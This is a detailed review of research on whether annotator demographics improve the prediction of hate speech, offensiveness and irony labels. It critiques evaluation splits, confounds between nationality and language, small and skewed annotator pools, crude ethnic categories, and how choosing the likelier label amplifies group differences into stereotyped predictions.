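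Holding out both annotators and comments would leave a test set of about 290 labels by 39 people for the offensiveness part of POPQUORN. Cai and Zafarani considered this too small to be reliable and held out only comments there. Measuring Hate Speech is large enough to hold out both. Their main test set from it, after they removed the "unclear" labels, has 7,596 labels by 2,127 people on 6,242 comments. But at least 78% of those comments have only one label, so the test set contains few direct comparisons between people who read the same text.

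### 1,400 ways to split one dataset

Cai and Zafarani studied when demographics help. They split the Measuring Hate Speech data at random 1,400 times, always holding out both comments and annotators, and did this once with three possible answers and once with two. For each split, they trained a small classifier with and without demographics, using five random seeds and a frozen Sentence-BERT text encoder. The demographic version averaged one learned embedding per attribute and concatenated the result with the text vector. They measured the gain from demographics in AUC, averaged over the seeds.

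They then correlated the gain with properties of the split. The most important is disagreement, which they calculate for each comment as normalised entropy:

disagreement = −Σ p_c log p_c / log C,

where p_c is the share of annotators who chose answer c, and C is the number of possible answers. It is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are evenly spread. With three possible answers, two annotators who disagree give a value of 0.63, while three annotators who split 2–1 give 0.58. The measure therefore depends on how many people happened to label a comment, which is a weakness when most comments have so few labels.

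| Property of the split | Correlation with gain, three answers | Correlation with gain, two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean disagreement in training | −0.315 | −0.885 |
| Mean disagreement in the test set | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Share of "unclear" labels in the test set | 0.258 | – |
| Number of training comments | 0.244 | 0.702 |
| Number of training labels | 0.201 | 0.526 |
| Number of test profiles also present in training | 0.156 | 0.081 |

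They derive four favourable conditions from these results: training annotators mostly agree while test annotators disagree, the answers are fine-grained enough to record doubt, the training set is large, and the profiles in the test set also occur in training. They explain the first condition by saying that consistent training labels make group patterns easier to learn, while disagreement on test comments leaves more for those patterns to explain. The second follows from the near-zero correlation with test disagreement in the two-answer version, where removing "unclear" had already deleted most of the disagreement.

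The correlations show where the gain is larger, not whether it is above zero. With three answers they are also modest, and a regression on training disagreement, test disagreement, training size and profile overlap explains 19% of the variation in the gain. Some of the high correlations for two answers are fragile too. The number of training comments correlates with the gain at 0.702, but the rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme cases, is only 0.206, so a minority of unusual splits probably produces most of the higher figure. All 1,400 splits also recombine the same comments and people, so they are far from independent.

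### One split with a gain and one without

Cai and Zafarani examined two splits in detail to show how much the conditions matter. Mean disagreement in Split A is 0.21 in the training set and 0.75 in the test set, while in Split B it is 0.26 and 0.24. They tested each split with the small classifier described above and with BERTweet, a language model pretrained on tweets, which they fine-tuned with a new token for each demographic category. They also ran both models with shuffled profiles as a control. The scores are AUC values multiplied by 100.

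| Split and model | Text only | Shuffled profiles | Real profiles | Demographic gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, frozen Sentence-BERT | 64.73 | 64.54 | 66.01 | +1.28 |
| A, fine-tuned BERTweet | 78.03 | 77.93 | 78.21 | +0.18 |
| B, frozen Sentence-BERT | 92.26 | 91.91 | 92.25 | −0.01 |
| B, fine-tuned BERTweet | 90.41 | 90.09 | 90.40 | −0.01 |

The gain of 1.28 points on new annotators disappeared when the profiles were shuffled. It is better evidence for group patterns than any of the gains on instance splits, because the model could not have identified the new annotators from their profiles. Some of the relationship between demographics and hate speech labels therefore carries over from one set of annotators to another.

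On the same split, replacing the frozen encoder with fine-tuned BERTweet raised the text-only score by 13.3 points, about ten times the gain from adding demographics. With BERTweet, the gain from demographics fell to 0.18. Cai and Zafarani attribute the difference in gains to how each model uses demographics, but the weaker text model may simply have left more errors for demographics to correct.

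Split A is also an unusual test set, with a mean disagreement of 0.75 compared with 0.17 for the main hate speech test set. A large random sample of comments would hardly reach 0.75, so Split A must consist mostly of comments their annotators disagreed on. A deployed system can't select such comments in advance, because it would need the labels to find them. Cai and Zafarani call the two splits representative but don't explain how they chose them. If they picked Split A from many candidates partly because its gain was large, a new split with the same properties would probably show a smaller gain.

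Shuffled profiles scored below text alone in all four rows, by 0.10 to 0.35 points. On Split B, real profiles scored about 0.3 points higher than shuffled ones but only matched text alone. One reading is that any additional input slightly reduces the model's accuracy, and that the demographic information on this split was just enough to offset the loss.

### A model that uses demographics only when the text is unclear

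Cai and Zafarani concluded that a model should use demographics selectively, and built one that does. It starts from a text-only classifier, trained on individual labels and on each comment's soft label so that its uncertainty reflects how much annotators disagree. For each text, this classifier, which is frozen after training, outputs a vector h, logits z_text and a probability for each label.

The second step measures the classifier's uncertainty, u, with the same normalised entropy as before, now applied to the predicted probabilities. A gate then converts u into a number between 0 and 1:

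α = σ((u − τ) / T).

Here σ is the logistic function, τ is the uncertainty at which the gate is half open, and T sets how abruptly it opens. Meanwhile, a small network receives the text vector and the averaged demographic embedding and computes a correction r to the logits. The final logits are

z = z_text + α r.

The network receives both the text and the profile, so the correction can vary from text to text rather than only shifting the base rate.

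The best settings for BERTweet on the hate speech data were τ = 0.55 and T = 0.08. Suppose the network computes the same correction for an annotator on two texts, lowering the log-odds of "hate" by 0.6.

| Step | Confident text | Uncertain text |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only probability of "hate" | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Normalised entropy, u | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| Gate, α | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Change in log-odds, α × (−0.6) | −0.02 | −0.60 |
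| Final probability of "hate" | 0.95 | 0.40 |

The demographic correction barely changes the first prediction and reverses the second. The gate is half open when the text model gives one label a probability of about 0.87, and about 90% open at 0.80, so it blocks demographics only when the text model's confidence is high.

Training follows the same principle by weighting each example's loss by (1 − ρ) + ρα, with ρ = 0.5 in this setting. The uncertain text therefore has a weight of about 1 and the confident one about 0.52.

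The next table compares the gated model with simpler ways of adding a profile. ToxDect-RoBERTa is a version of RoBERTa trained to detect toxic language. LLaMA and Qwen are small language models, fine-tuned with the profile written out in words. Each figure is the gain in AUC points over the same model given only the text.

| Model and way of adding the profile | Measuring Hate Speech: new comments, new annotators | POPQUORN: new comments, familiar annotators |
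|---|---|---|
| BERTweet, added tokens | +0.15 | +2.39 |
| BERTweet, gated correction | +0.32 | +4.16 |
| ToxDect-RoBERTa, added tokens | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| ToxDect-RoBERTa, gated correction | +0.16 | +2.05 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B, profile in words | +0.49 | +2.43 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, profile in words | +0.60 | +7.53 |

(The paper gives 2.27 for ToxDect-RoBERTa's gated correction on POPQUORN, but that is the distance from the version with added tokens.)

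The gated correction did better than added tokens in all four comparisons, but for new annotators the larger of its two gains was 0.32 points, about three more correctly ranked pairs per thousand. The two small language models gained slightly more than that from a plain description of the annotator.

The gains on POPQUORN are several times larger in five of the six rows, but the models had already seen its annotators, each of whom had about 35 labels in the training set. Cai and Zafarani attribute the larger gains to the small number of training comments, 1,050, and to Pei and Jurgens having selected comments that divide people. Both probably contribute. But Orlikowski and colleagues used the same POPQUORN data and found that the gain from attributes almost disappeared for new annotators, so a good part of the gain probably comes from the models recognizing individual annotators.

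The gate itself may contribute little. When Cai and Zafarani kept it permanently open, BERTweet's AUC on the hate speech data rose slightly, from 87.39 to 87.50, while its macro F1 fell from 77.31 to 76.92. The benefit seems to come mainly from adding demographics as a separate correction to a finished text model. The correction helped most on comments that annotators disagreed on, and it could make predictions worse on comments where they all agreed.

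To remove the influence of the text, they also compared pairs of annotators who had given opposite labels to the same comment. They checked whether the model assigned a higher probability of "hate" to the annotator who had chosen that label. A text-only model can't rank the two because it assigns both the same probability. The model ranked more pairs correctly with real profiles than with shuffled ones, so the correction does use some information about the annotators. At most 1,354 comments in the hate speech test set have two or more labels, which limits the number of pairs available for this comparison.

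### Other tests on people the model has not seen

*You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed early on that information about annotators can raise accuracy for those seen in training and lower it for new ones. It gave classifiers a learned vector for each annotator and another summarising the labels that person had given elsewhere, but no demographics. On tweets labelled for sentiment, the two vectors together raised BERT's accuracy from 47.1% to 64.6% when the test annotators had appeared in training. When the annotators were new, accuracy fell from 43.9% with text alone to 37.9%. For new annotators on the other four datasets with many annotators, the vectors changed accuracy by less than two points and never improved it noticeably. The paper describes the loss on most datasets as minimal, but the more important result is that none of the 17-point gain carried over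 to new annotators.

With demographics, the comparison should be fairer, because the model could have learned what a new person's age or gender means. Lo and colleagues tested this in PERSEVAL, where they call the people in the test set "users" and those who supply the training labels "annotators". They fine-tuned RoBERTa with and without a special token for each of the user's traits. The table shows F1 for the positive class, except for DICES, where it shows macro F1 over three answers.

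| Dataset | Texts new: text only | Texts new: with traits | Texts seen in training: text only | Texts seen in training: with traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, irony | 0.555 | 0.542 | 0.579 | 0.575 |
| BREXIT, abusive language | 0.567 | 0.558 | 0.592 | 0.587 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.688 | 0.691 | 0.696 | 0.700 |
| DICES-350, chatbot safety | 0.340 | 0.400 | 0.440 | 0.453 |

Traits lowered F1 slightly on irony and abusive language and raised it slightly on hate speech. The BREXIT result is weak evidence about people in general, because only six people labelled the whole dataset and the test users are among them.

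DICES is the exception, with a gain of 0.060 when the texts were new. The text-only model was very weak there, since a model that always answered "safe" would already score up to about 0.27. When the conversations also appeared in training, which helps the text-only model, the gain from traits shrank to 0.013, and the average F1 per user fell from 0.448 to 0.439. In Cai and Zafarani's Split A, demographics also help with new people mainly when the model predicts poorly from the text. Lo and colleagues did not shuffle the traits, so part of the gain on DICES could come just from more varied predictions, which raise macro F1 when a model otherwise rarely predicts the less common answers.

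### The pool as a sample of the population

In all these tests, the new annotators come from the same pool as the training annotators, so the tests can't detect a problem that affects the whole pool.

The simplest such problem is that some groups contain too few annotators. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (*LLM-as-a-Demographic*, 2026) compared language models with groups of annotators, using three datasets from Orlikowski and colleagues' experiments. They first removed categories with too few people, which left two genders, eight age groups, three races and three levels of education, or 144 possible profiles. The offensiveness data then had 251 annotators, on average fewer than two per profile, so Occhipinti and colleagues combined at most two attributes at a time. Their evaluation excludes anyone outside the remaining categories, such as people who are not Asian, Black or white.

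The number of annotators from a group limits how well a model can learn that group's average, however many labels each annotator gives. Suppose general severity varies within a group with a standard deviation of 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The average of six members then has a standard error of 0.8 / √6 ≈ 0.33 points. That is larger than the difference in the POPQUORN data, where Black annotators' ratings were 0.29 points higher than white annotators'. Reducing the error to 0.1 points would take 64 members.

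Cercas Curry, La Cava and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perspectivist Social Meaning via Demographic-Conditioned Fusion Embeddings*, used 543 annotators from the United States and the United Kingdom, who marked social meanings such as trust, power or support in online posts. Adding gender, age group and nationality raised the main score, the area under the precision-recall curve, from 0.389 to 0.414, while shuffled profiles lowered it to 0.384. The best design only added a demographic shift to the text model's logits. Deeper combinations did no better, and Cercas Curry and colleagues suspect that each group had too few annotators for them. Many people share a profile when there are only three attributes, so the gain is less likely than in other studies to come from recognizing individual annotators. But the test set holds out only texts, not annotators, and nobody has yet shown that the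 gain extends to new annotators.

One proposed remedy is to add artificial labels. Xu and colleagues asked a language model to label texts as if it were a person with a particular profile, then mixed its labels with the human ones. Its labels agreed moderately well with those of real annotators, and the best way to mix the two differed between datasets. Artificial labels can cover profiles that no annotator has, but they add no new people to the sample. They also cannot be checked against real labels for a group with no annotators.

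Recruitment is a harder problem because recruiting more annotators doesn't solve it. People who label posts for pay probably spend more time online than others their age, and may have grown used to rude comments. Suppose half of a group is often online and would rate a set of comments 2.0 on average, while the other half would rate them 3.0, so the group's true average is 2.5. If 90% of the recruited members come from the first half, the model learns an average of 2.1, whether there are 20 recruits or 2,000. Matching the pool to the census by sex, age and race doesn't help, since both halves have the same recorded profile. Testing on held-out annotators doesn't reveal the error either, because they come from the same skewed pool.

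A model with low average error can still predict some annotators poorly. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and found larger errors for annotators who often disagree with others, the people for whom individual prediction was supposed to be useful. The number of labels a person had given made no detectable difference. None of the algorithms used demographics, and all needed at least one label from each annotator in training. Part of the result is unavoidable, because a model that relies on the majority's answer is wrong more often about people who depart from it.

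Many annotator pools also come from a single country, such as the United States in the data of Orlikowski and colleagues. A model trained on such data can't learn how nationality relates to the labels, and what it learns about race or education may apply only in that country.

Finally, labels become outdated as new insults appear and old ones lose their force, which affects any text classifier. Demographic features add another problem, because people move between age groups. Someone who was 22 in 2021 is 27 in 2026, so a model trained on 2021 labels with an age group of 25 to 34 now predicts for that person from the labels of an earlier generation. This is correct if the differences between groups come from age itself, but if they come from generation, the model should have kept the person in the younger group. Lo and colleagues record generation in three of their datasets, which avoids this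 error but risks the opposite one if the differences come from age. Separating the two effects would require labels collected years apart, which none of the tests described here used.

### A different pool or a different country

In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models on POPQUORN, DICES or D3CODE and tested each model on the two remaining datasets. D3CODE is an offensiveness dataset with annotators from 21 countries. A text-only version of the models estimates how a broad population would see the post, then gives a yes-or-no answer. A second version also receives the annotator's profile, and a third must reason explicitly about how someone with this profile might react.

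| Target and measure | Text only | With profile | With profile and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual labels, F1 (higher is better) | 0.362 | 0.340 | 0.345 |
| Share of a group that is offended, mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.222 | 0.199 | 0.198 |
| Share of all annotators who are offended, mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.150 | 0.108 | 0.088 |

Demographics made predictions of individual labels worse, but appeared to help with predictions for groups and whole populations. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to the large amount of individual variation in a person's label that demographics can't predict. Averaging over n people shrinks the variance of this noise from σ² to σ²/n, so a small pattern shared by the group becomes visible.

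The argument is sound, but Wang and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accurate profiles. The text-only model receives the same input for every annotator and always produces the most likely output, so its estimate of the offended share can only be 0 or 1. Suppose 30% of the annotators found a post offensive. If the text-only model predicts "no" for everyone, its squared error is 0.3² = 0.09. A model that predicted "yes" for a randomly chosen 10% would have an error of 0.2² = 0.04, without any information about who was offended. Adding profiles varies the input and therefore the predictions, which could lower the error even if the profiles were false. Shuffling the profiles among annotators would separate this effect from that of accurate demographic information, but Wang and colleagues don't report that control.

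Transfer between datasets is also harder than transfer to new people alone, because the datasets record different attributes. POPQUORN and DICES record race and education, while D3CODE records region, country and socioeconomic status. Only age and gender occur in all three. When a model trained on POPQUORN is tested on D3CODE, any effect of "Japan" on its predictions must therefore come from its pretraining. All three tasks concern offensive or unsafe language, so the results don't show whether a pattern learned on hate speech would help with irony.

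Wang and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a test on a new country. They trained one model on D3CODE after removing annotators who were from Brazil or Oceania, were over 50, had their gender recorded as "other", or belonged to one particular socioeconomic level out of ten, then tested it on these groups together. Its F1 for individual labels was 0.352 on the unseen groups and 0.349 on the familiar ones. Its estimates of the offended share were clearly worse for the unseen groups, with a mean squared error of 0.122 against 0.070.

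They take the similar F1 scores as a sign that the model generalises to unseen groups. But its balanced accuracy was about 0.55 on both sets of people, where guessing gives 0.50, so it had little room to drop. The experiment also has no text-only baseline, and a model that ignored the profile could have scored equally well on both sets. It therefore doesn't test whether knowing that someone is Brazilian improves the prediction of their labels when the training data includes no Brazilian annotators.

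## What nationality and ethnicity stand for

On the irony data, nationality and ethnicity improved the McMaster system's soft-label predictions more than any other attribute. Sanghani and colleagues suggest this is because the annotators come from many countries and people's viewpoints vary with where they are from. But in MultiPICo, an annotator's origin is also closely related to the language of the texts they read. Nationality could therefore improve predictions even if the model learns nothing about culture.

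### The four origin variables

MultiPICo records each annotator's nationality, ethnicity, country of birth and country of residence. Sanghani and colleagues trained a separate model with each of these attributes and each of the others, and scored the models on a scale where lower is better.

| Information besides the text | Soft-label distance | Error on individual labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.450 | 0.318 |
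| Nationality | 0.435 | 0.307 |
| Ethnicity | 0.435 | 0.311 |
| Country of birth | 0.442 | 0.309 |
| Country of residence | 0.470 | 0.329 |
| Employment status | 0.442 | 0.313 |
| Age | 0.443 | 0.314 |
| Gender | 0.444 | 0.310 |
| Student status | 0.449 | 0.315 |

With two labels, the Manhattan distance is twice the gap between the predicted and the observed share of "ironic". The text-only model was therefore off by an average of 22.5 percentage points per reply, and the nationality model by 21.75.

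Employment status, age and gender each reduced the distance by 0.006 to 0.008, about half as much as nationality, although none of them indicates where a person is from. The models with demographics may share some advantage over the text-only model, such as a larger encoder. The nationality model beat the employment, age and gender models by only 0.007 to 0.009 in distance and 0.003 to 0.007 in error. The ethnicity model did slightly worse than the gender model on individual labels.

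The classifier performed 0.020 worse with country of residence as an input than with no demographic information, a loss larger than the gain from nationality. Because the classifier could have learned to give a useless attribute no weight, the loss must come from overfitting or chance.

After preliminary tests, Sanghani and colleagues kept country of residence in the submitted system and dropped nationality and country of birth. The later ablation suggested the opposite choice, since nationality alone did best and residence alone did worst.

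Nationality and country of birth contain nearly the same information, so comparing their scores also gives a rough check on how precise the scores are. MultiPICo has 25 Austrian nationals and 25 people born in Austria, for example, and the counts for Portugal are the same. Yet the nationality and country-of-birth models differ by 0.007 in distance, about as much as nationality's lead over employment status.

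### What chance could produce

Sanghani and colleagues report one score per model, and the best of several scores tends to look better than it should. Without residence, the seven single-attribute models have an average distance of 0.441 and a standard deviation of 0.005. If seven scores varied around that average purely by chance, the lowest would on average be 1.35 standard deviations below it:

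0.441 − 1.35 × 0.005 ≈ 0.435.

Nationality and ethnicity both have that score. The standard deviation includes any real differences between the attributes, so the calculation can't rule out an effect of nationality. But chance alone could explain why one or two attributes scored higher than the rest.

Training changes unrelated to annotators can have larger effects. The PromotionGo system, described in *PromotionGo at LeWiDi-2025* (Huang, Abeynayake and Cui, 2025), used no information about the annotators. Its plain model had a distance of 0.451, almost the same as McMaster's text-only model. Adding copies of the training examples with the post and reply in reverse order raised the distance to 0.473. Instead averaging five models, each trained on a fifth of the original data, lowered it to 0.417. Translating the training texts into all nine languages lowered it to 0.411, and combining translation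 with averaging lowered it to 0.392. The best official score in the shared task was 0.422.

These changes show that a difference of 0.015 is small on this dataset, and that better modelling of the text can improve the score by much more. Because the changes were deliberate, they don't measure how much a score varies when someone repeats the same training run.

### Nationality as a sign of language

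Even if the gain from nationality is real, it could come from the language of the texts, because MultiPICo covers nine languages, several of them in more than one regional variety. The corpus's creators, Casola, Frenda and colleagues, seem to have filled a quota of annotators for each variety, since twelve nationalities have between 24 and 27 annotators each. These include the Spanish-speaking countries Spain (24), Mexico (25), Colombia (25) and Argentina (24), and countries as different in size as Austria (25) and Brazil (24). Australia and Ireland have 15 each.

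For more than 70% of the 506 annotators, nationality corresponds to only one of the nine languages. The main exceptions are people from India, the United States, Canada and Switzerland, where more than one of these languages is in common use.

This makes it hard to separate the annotators from the texts. Imagine that Dutch annotators label 20% of Dutch replies ironic, and that Egyptian annotators label 45% of Arabic replies ironic. Dutch people may be more reluctant to call something ironic, or the Dutch replies in the corpus may contain less irony. In a simple model,

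log-odds of "ironic" = a(language) + b(nationality) + c(reply),

where c is how ironic a reply is compared with others in its language. If only Dutch people read Dutch and they read nothing else, the data determine the sum of a and b for them but not either term separately. The McMaster model has no input for language, so its nationality term can absorb both.

The language subsets seem to differ. Huang and colleagues found distances below 0.4 for English and Dutch and higher distances for Portuguese, French, German and Italian. They cite relatively large training sets for English and Dutch as a reason, but Dutch has only 637 training texts, fewer than any other language except Hindi. Italian has 646 and still did worse than Dutch. Something else must differ between the subsets, possibly how often annotators chose "ironic" or how often they agreed.

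A text-only model can also recognise Dutch and learn a base rate for Dutch replies. Nationality adds information about language only if the text model misses some of it, and McMaster's might for two reasons. RoBERTa-Large was pretrained on English, while 84% of the test texts are in other languages. Even a good encoder may be unable to identify whether a five-word Spanish reply is from Colombia or Argentina. If annotators mostly read texts from their own country, their nationality would indicate the regional variety and any difference in how often its replies are ironic.

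The evidence that the English encoder is the cause is mixed. Huang and colleagues used XLM-R, which was pretrained on about a hundred languages, and its plain version did no better than McMaster's text-only model. With cross-entropy loss, the kind McMaster used, its distance was 0.034 higher. But they used the small version of XLM-R, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the pretraining languages from that of model size.

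### Why residence did worse

The poor result for country of residence fits the language explanation. 126 annotators are nationals of India, Brazil, Colombia, Argentina or Egypt, but no annotator lives in any of those countries. The same is true of some other countries, so in total 163 annotators (32%) must live outside their country of nationality.

Residence therefore often suggests the wrong language. The dataset has 54 annotators who live in the United Kingdom but only 18 British nationals in total, so at least two-thirds of the UK residents are foreign nationals. Some of them may have judged replies in Hindi, Arabic or Portuguese. F, the invented annotator from the earlier examples, was born in Brazil, has Portuguese nationality and lives in Germany. If she had signed up to judge Portuguese replies, her nationality and birthplace would both indicate the right language, but her country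 of residence would suggest German.

Culture could also explain this, if people acquire their sense of irony where they grow up and keep it when they move. But the pattern makes it harder to say which culture the model has learned about. All 39 Indian annotators live abroad, possibly because the crowdworking platform accepted workers only in certain countries. The model therefore learns about "India" only from emigrants, and people living in India may judge irony differently.

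### Ethnicity as a rougher sign of origin

Ethnicity has only six values, including "unknown", and nationality has 33, yet both reached the same soft-label distance. If annotators from different parts of the world chose different ethnic categories, ethnicity may carry some of the same information about language as nationality.

The counts suggest that some ethnicity and nationality groups consist largely of the same people. There are 44 Asian annotators and 39 Indian nationals. The ethnicity list has no category for Arabs or Latin Americans, who have to choose from "White", "Black", "Asian", "Mixed" and "Other". "Mixed" and "Other" together contain 130 people, while 148 annotators are nationals of Arab or Latin American countries. These totals don't prove that the groups overlap. A table of ethnicity by language would show how much the two overlap, and adding ethnicity to a model that already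 uses language would show whether it improves the predictions.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

Cultural differences might lead Argentinians and Spaniards to find different replies ironic, even if they use the label equally often. The McMaster model can't learn this pattern because its linear layer can represent little more than a base-rate shift. If the gain is cultural, it must come from people in some countries calling replies ironic more often overall.

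Sanghani and colleagues also plot the vectors that the model learned for each nationality and note some regional clusters. Each vector affects the predictions only through the size of the shift it produces. The clusters could therefore reflect similar shifts among Spanish-speaking countries, either because their people judge irony alike or because the Spanish texts contain a similar amount of it.

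The following tests would help to tell them apart.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People from some countries call replies ironic more often | Take pairs of annotators of different nationalities who disagreed about the same reply | The model usually gives "ironic" a higher probability for the person who chose it |
| Nationality reveals the language or regional variety of the text | Give both models the language and variety of each text | Nationality no longer improves predictions |
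| The encoder reads most of the languages poorly | Use a multilingual encoder of the same size | The gain from nationality shrinks |
| The scores differ by chance | Train each model many times with different random seeds | The gain is within the normal variation between runs |

The first test is the most direct because both annotators read the same text, so its language can't explain their disagreement. The second would be easy to run because Leonardelli and colleagues released the variety of each text with the data.

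Another useful control would shuffle nationalities only among annotators who worked in the same language. The profiles would still reveal the language but would no longer match each annotator's own country. If most of the gain remained, it came from language. An ordinary shuffle across the whole dataset would remove the information about both language and country, so it couldn't separate their effects.

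Identifying individual annotators is unlikely to explain much of this gain. Only six nationalities have a single annotator, and those six people make up 1.2% of all annotators. Halving the error on all their labels would lower the overall error by about 0.002, compared with the 0.011 gain from nationality.

### Evidence with the language known or held constant

Two other sources offer some evidence of what remains when language is taken into account. For *EPIC*, Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues collected conversations in five regional varieties of English and recruited annotators from the five corresponding countries. All the texts are in English, so differences between languages can't explain any effect of nationality.

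In Hu and Collier's regression, annotator variables explained more of the variance in EPIC than in most of their other datasets, which suggests that an annotator's background can be related to irony labels even within one language. But that result isn't specific to nationality, and in tests by Lo and colleagues, annotators' traits did not improve predictions for new EPIC annotators.

The second source is *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025), which describes the system that won the shared task. For the irony data, the system's prompt includes the language and regional variety of each text and, on average, about 16 of the annotator's own labels. Removing the demographics raised the error on individual labels from 0.289 to 0.295 and the soft-label distance from 0.422 to 0.430. Both changes were statistically significant, but removing demographics made no significant difference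 on the other three datasets.

Demographics may contribute a little even when the language is already available to the model. But the evidence is weak because Sorensen and Choi removed the whole profile rather than nationality alone. They also appear to have changed the prompt without retraining the model, which can reduce accuracy just because the input no longer resembles the training data. The demographics line is empty in their example prompt for the irony task, so it is unclear how many annotators' profiles the model received.

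Good recruitment can avoid much of this problem. For the TikTok videos in the 2025 EXIST competition, Plaza and colleagues employed eight students in pairs of one man and one woman, and each pair labelled the same 1,000 videos. Differences between videos therefore can't explain a difference between the men and the women, but four people of each gender are too few to say much about men and women in general. To do the same for nationality, researchers would need people from several countries to label the same texts. For comparisons across languages, they would also need bilingual annotators who label texts in both languages.

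### What the categories contain

Even a well-designed experiment would have to work with the categories in the data, and some of MultiPICo's are very small. Fourteen of its 33 nationalities have eight or fewer annotators each, 40 in total. Only 13 annotators are Black, and 315 are white.

If the share of replies called ironic differs between annotators in a group with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average for these 13 people has a standard error of about 4 points. If the Black annotators worked in several languages, their average also depends on how many of them read each language.

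The larger categories have a different problem in that their members may have little in common. The 66 people in "Other" are grouped together only because none of the remaining options suited them. "White" can include an Argentinian reading Spanish and an Austrian reading German.

MultiPICo uses a single list of ethnicities for people from 33 countries. Its five named categories match the broad headings in the census of England and Wales, which puts "Arab" under "Other". Until 2024, the US government's standard counted people of Middle Eastern origin as white. An Egyptian might therefore choose "Other" or "White", depending on which system they know.

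"Mixed" also means different things in different places. About 3% of people in England and Wales chose it in the 2021 census. In Brazil's 2022 census, the nearest equivalent, "parda", was the largest category, with about 45% of the population. The model learns the same value for "Mixed" in both cases, even though F would belong to a small minority in England and Wales and to the largest group in Brazil.

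EXIST uses eight ethnic categories, including separate ones for Hispanic or Latino people and for Middle Eastern people. A Colombian annotator could choose "Hispanic or Latino" there but would have to choose something else in MultiPICo. A researcher who merges the two datasets can't recover the finer categories from MultiPICo's "Other". Even "White", which appears in both lists, may cover different people because the alternatives differ.

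### Race as a variable

Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) raise a more basic objection in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*. They criticise researchers for treating race as a fixed attribute of an individual, and argue that institutions and relations between people produce racial categories. They also argue that race has several dimensions, so how a person identifies, which box they tick on a form and how strangers classify them can all differ.

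The category recorded for an annotator may therefore not measure what affects their labels. If people judge a racist post more severely because they have experienced discrimination, then how others treat them matters more than the category they selected. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, annotators' racist beliefs also explained far more of the variance in ratings of anti-Black posts than their race did.

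Race is at least plausibly linked to ratings of racist posts in the United States. It is much less clear why being Asian should affect whether someone in Germany or Canada finds a reply ironic. Without such a reason, if adding ethnicity improves label prediction, language and recruitment are more likely explanations.

In *Racial Categories in Machine Learning*, Benthall and Haynes (2019) argue that a system can't detect racial inequality if it ignores race, but that using racial categories helps to reinforce those categories. They propose finding patterns of social segregation in the data and using these, instead of official racial categories, to define the groups that a fairness method should protect.

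Crude categories can still reveal unequal treatment. *Jury Learning* found that the standard toxicity classifier was less accurate for Black annotators than for Asian annotators. This comparison required data on annotators' race, but not knowledge of what caused the gap. Comparing average errors between groups also requires less of a category than predicting an individual's label from it, because the comparison can be useful even if the category's members disagree widely.

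The comparison requires enough people in each group. MultiPICo's test set has about 37 labels per annotator, or roughly 480 from the 13 Black annotators. If a model mispredicts about 31% of these labels, the 95% confidence interval for its error on this group extends at least 4 percentage points either side of the estimate. The interval would be wider if the model predicted some of the 13 people much better than others. This test set would therefore probably not reveal an error rate 3 points higher for Black annotators than for white annotators.

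## How demographic features produce stereotyped predictions

Even an accurately measured group difference can become a stereotype when a classifier has to choose a single label. Suppose two groups judge some borderline replies for irony, and for each reply, 45% of group A and 55% of group B say "ironic". A model that has learned these rates exactly and outputs the more likely label predicts "not ironic" for everyone in A and "ironic" for everyone in B, which turns a difference of 10 percentage points into one of 100.

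| How the model chooses a label | "Ironic" predicted in A | "Ironic" predicted in B | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelier label, text only | same label for everyone | same label for everyone | 50% |
| Likelier label, with the group | 0% | 100% | 55% |
| Random draw at the group's rate | 45% | 55% | 50.5% |

The stereotyped predictions are also the most accurate ones. The model gains 5 points of accuracy from knowing the group by predicting "not ironic" for everyone in A and "ironic" for everyone in B, so it gets every "ironic" label in A and every "not ironic" label in B wrong. Drawing each label at random according to the group's rates would reproduce those rates but be right only 0.45² + 0.55² = 50.5% of the time. A competition that ranks systems by error rate therefore rewards stereotyped predictions.

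Amplification across a dataset depends on how many texts are close to the threshold. Suppose B's log-odds of "ironic" are 0.4 higher than A's on every text, a pure base-rate shift that gives 45% for A and 55% for B on an evenly balanced text. Suppose also that the texts' scores follow a normal distribution centred on even odds. If the share of annotators who say "ironic" lies between 27% and 73% for 95% of the texts, the groups differ by about 9 percentage points on average, but their predicted labels differ on about 31% of texts. If the shares range from 2% to 98% instead, the groups differ by about 6 points on average and their predicted labels differ on about 8% of texts. Collections that favour borderline texts, such as the offensiveness part of POPQUORN, are therefore likely to produce more amplification than everyday text.

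### How much the decision rule contributes

Researchers first measured this kind of amplification in image recognition. For each activity, *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) compared the share of men in the training labels with the share in a model's predictions. For "serving", the share fell from 40% in the labels to 12% in the predictions. Amplification was strongest for activities whose labels leaned heavily towards one gender.

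A poor threshold can produce most of this effect. In *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021), overall amplification on one image dataset fell from 0.040 to 0.001, without retraining, when the threshold was adjusted so that the model predicted men in the same percentage of images as were labeled with men. The measure is imperfect, since the same paper shows it can be negative for a model that associates women with ovens.

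*Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem in a commercial model that inferred voters' race from information such as name and location. In North Carolina, assigning each voter the most likely category produced a share of African American voters 28.2% below the self-reported share. Inaccurate probabilities accounted for 16.3 points of the shortfall, and assigning the most likely category accounted for the other 11.9. The paper also proves that assigning the most likely category causes error even in a calibrated model, one whose stated probabilities match the true frequencies, unless the model is always certain.

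They recommend keeping the probabilities where possible. Where a task needs labels, they propose assigning them all together so that the totals match the average probabilities. This barely reduced accuracy, because voters' probabilities differed and the program could give the rarer label to the voters most likely to fit it.

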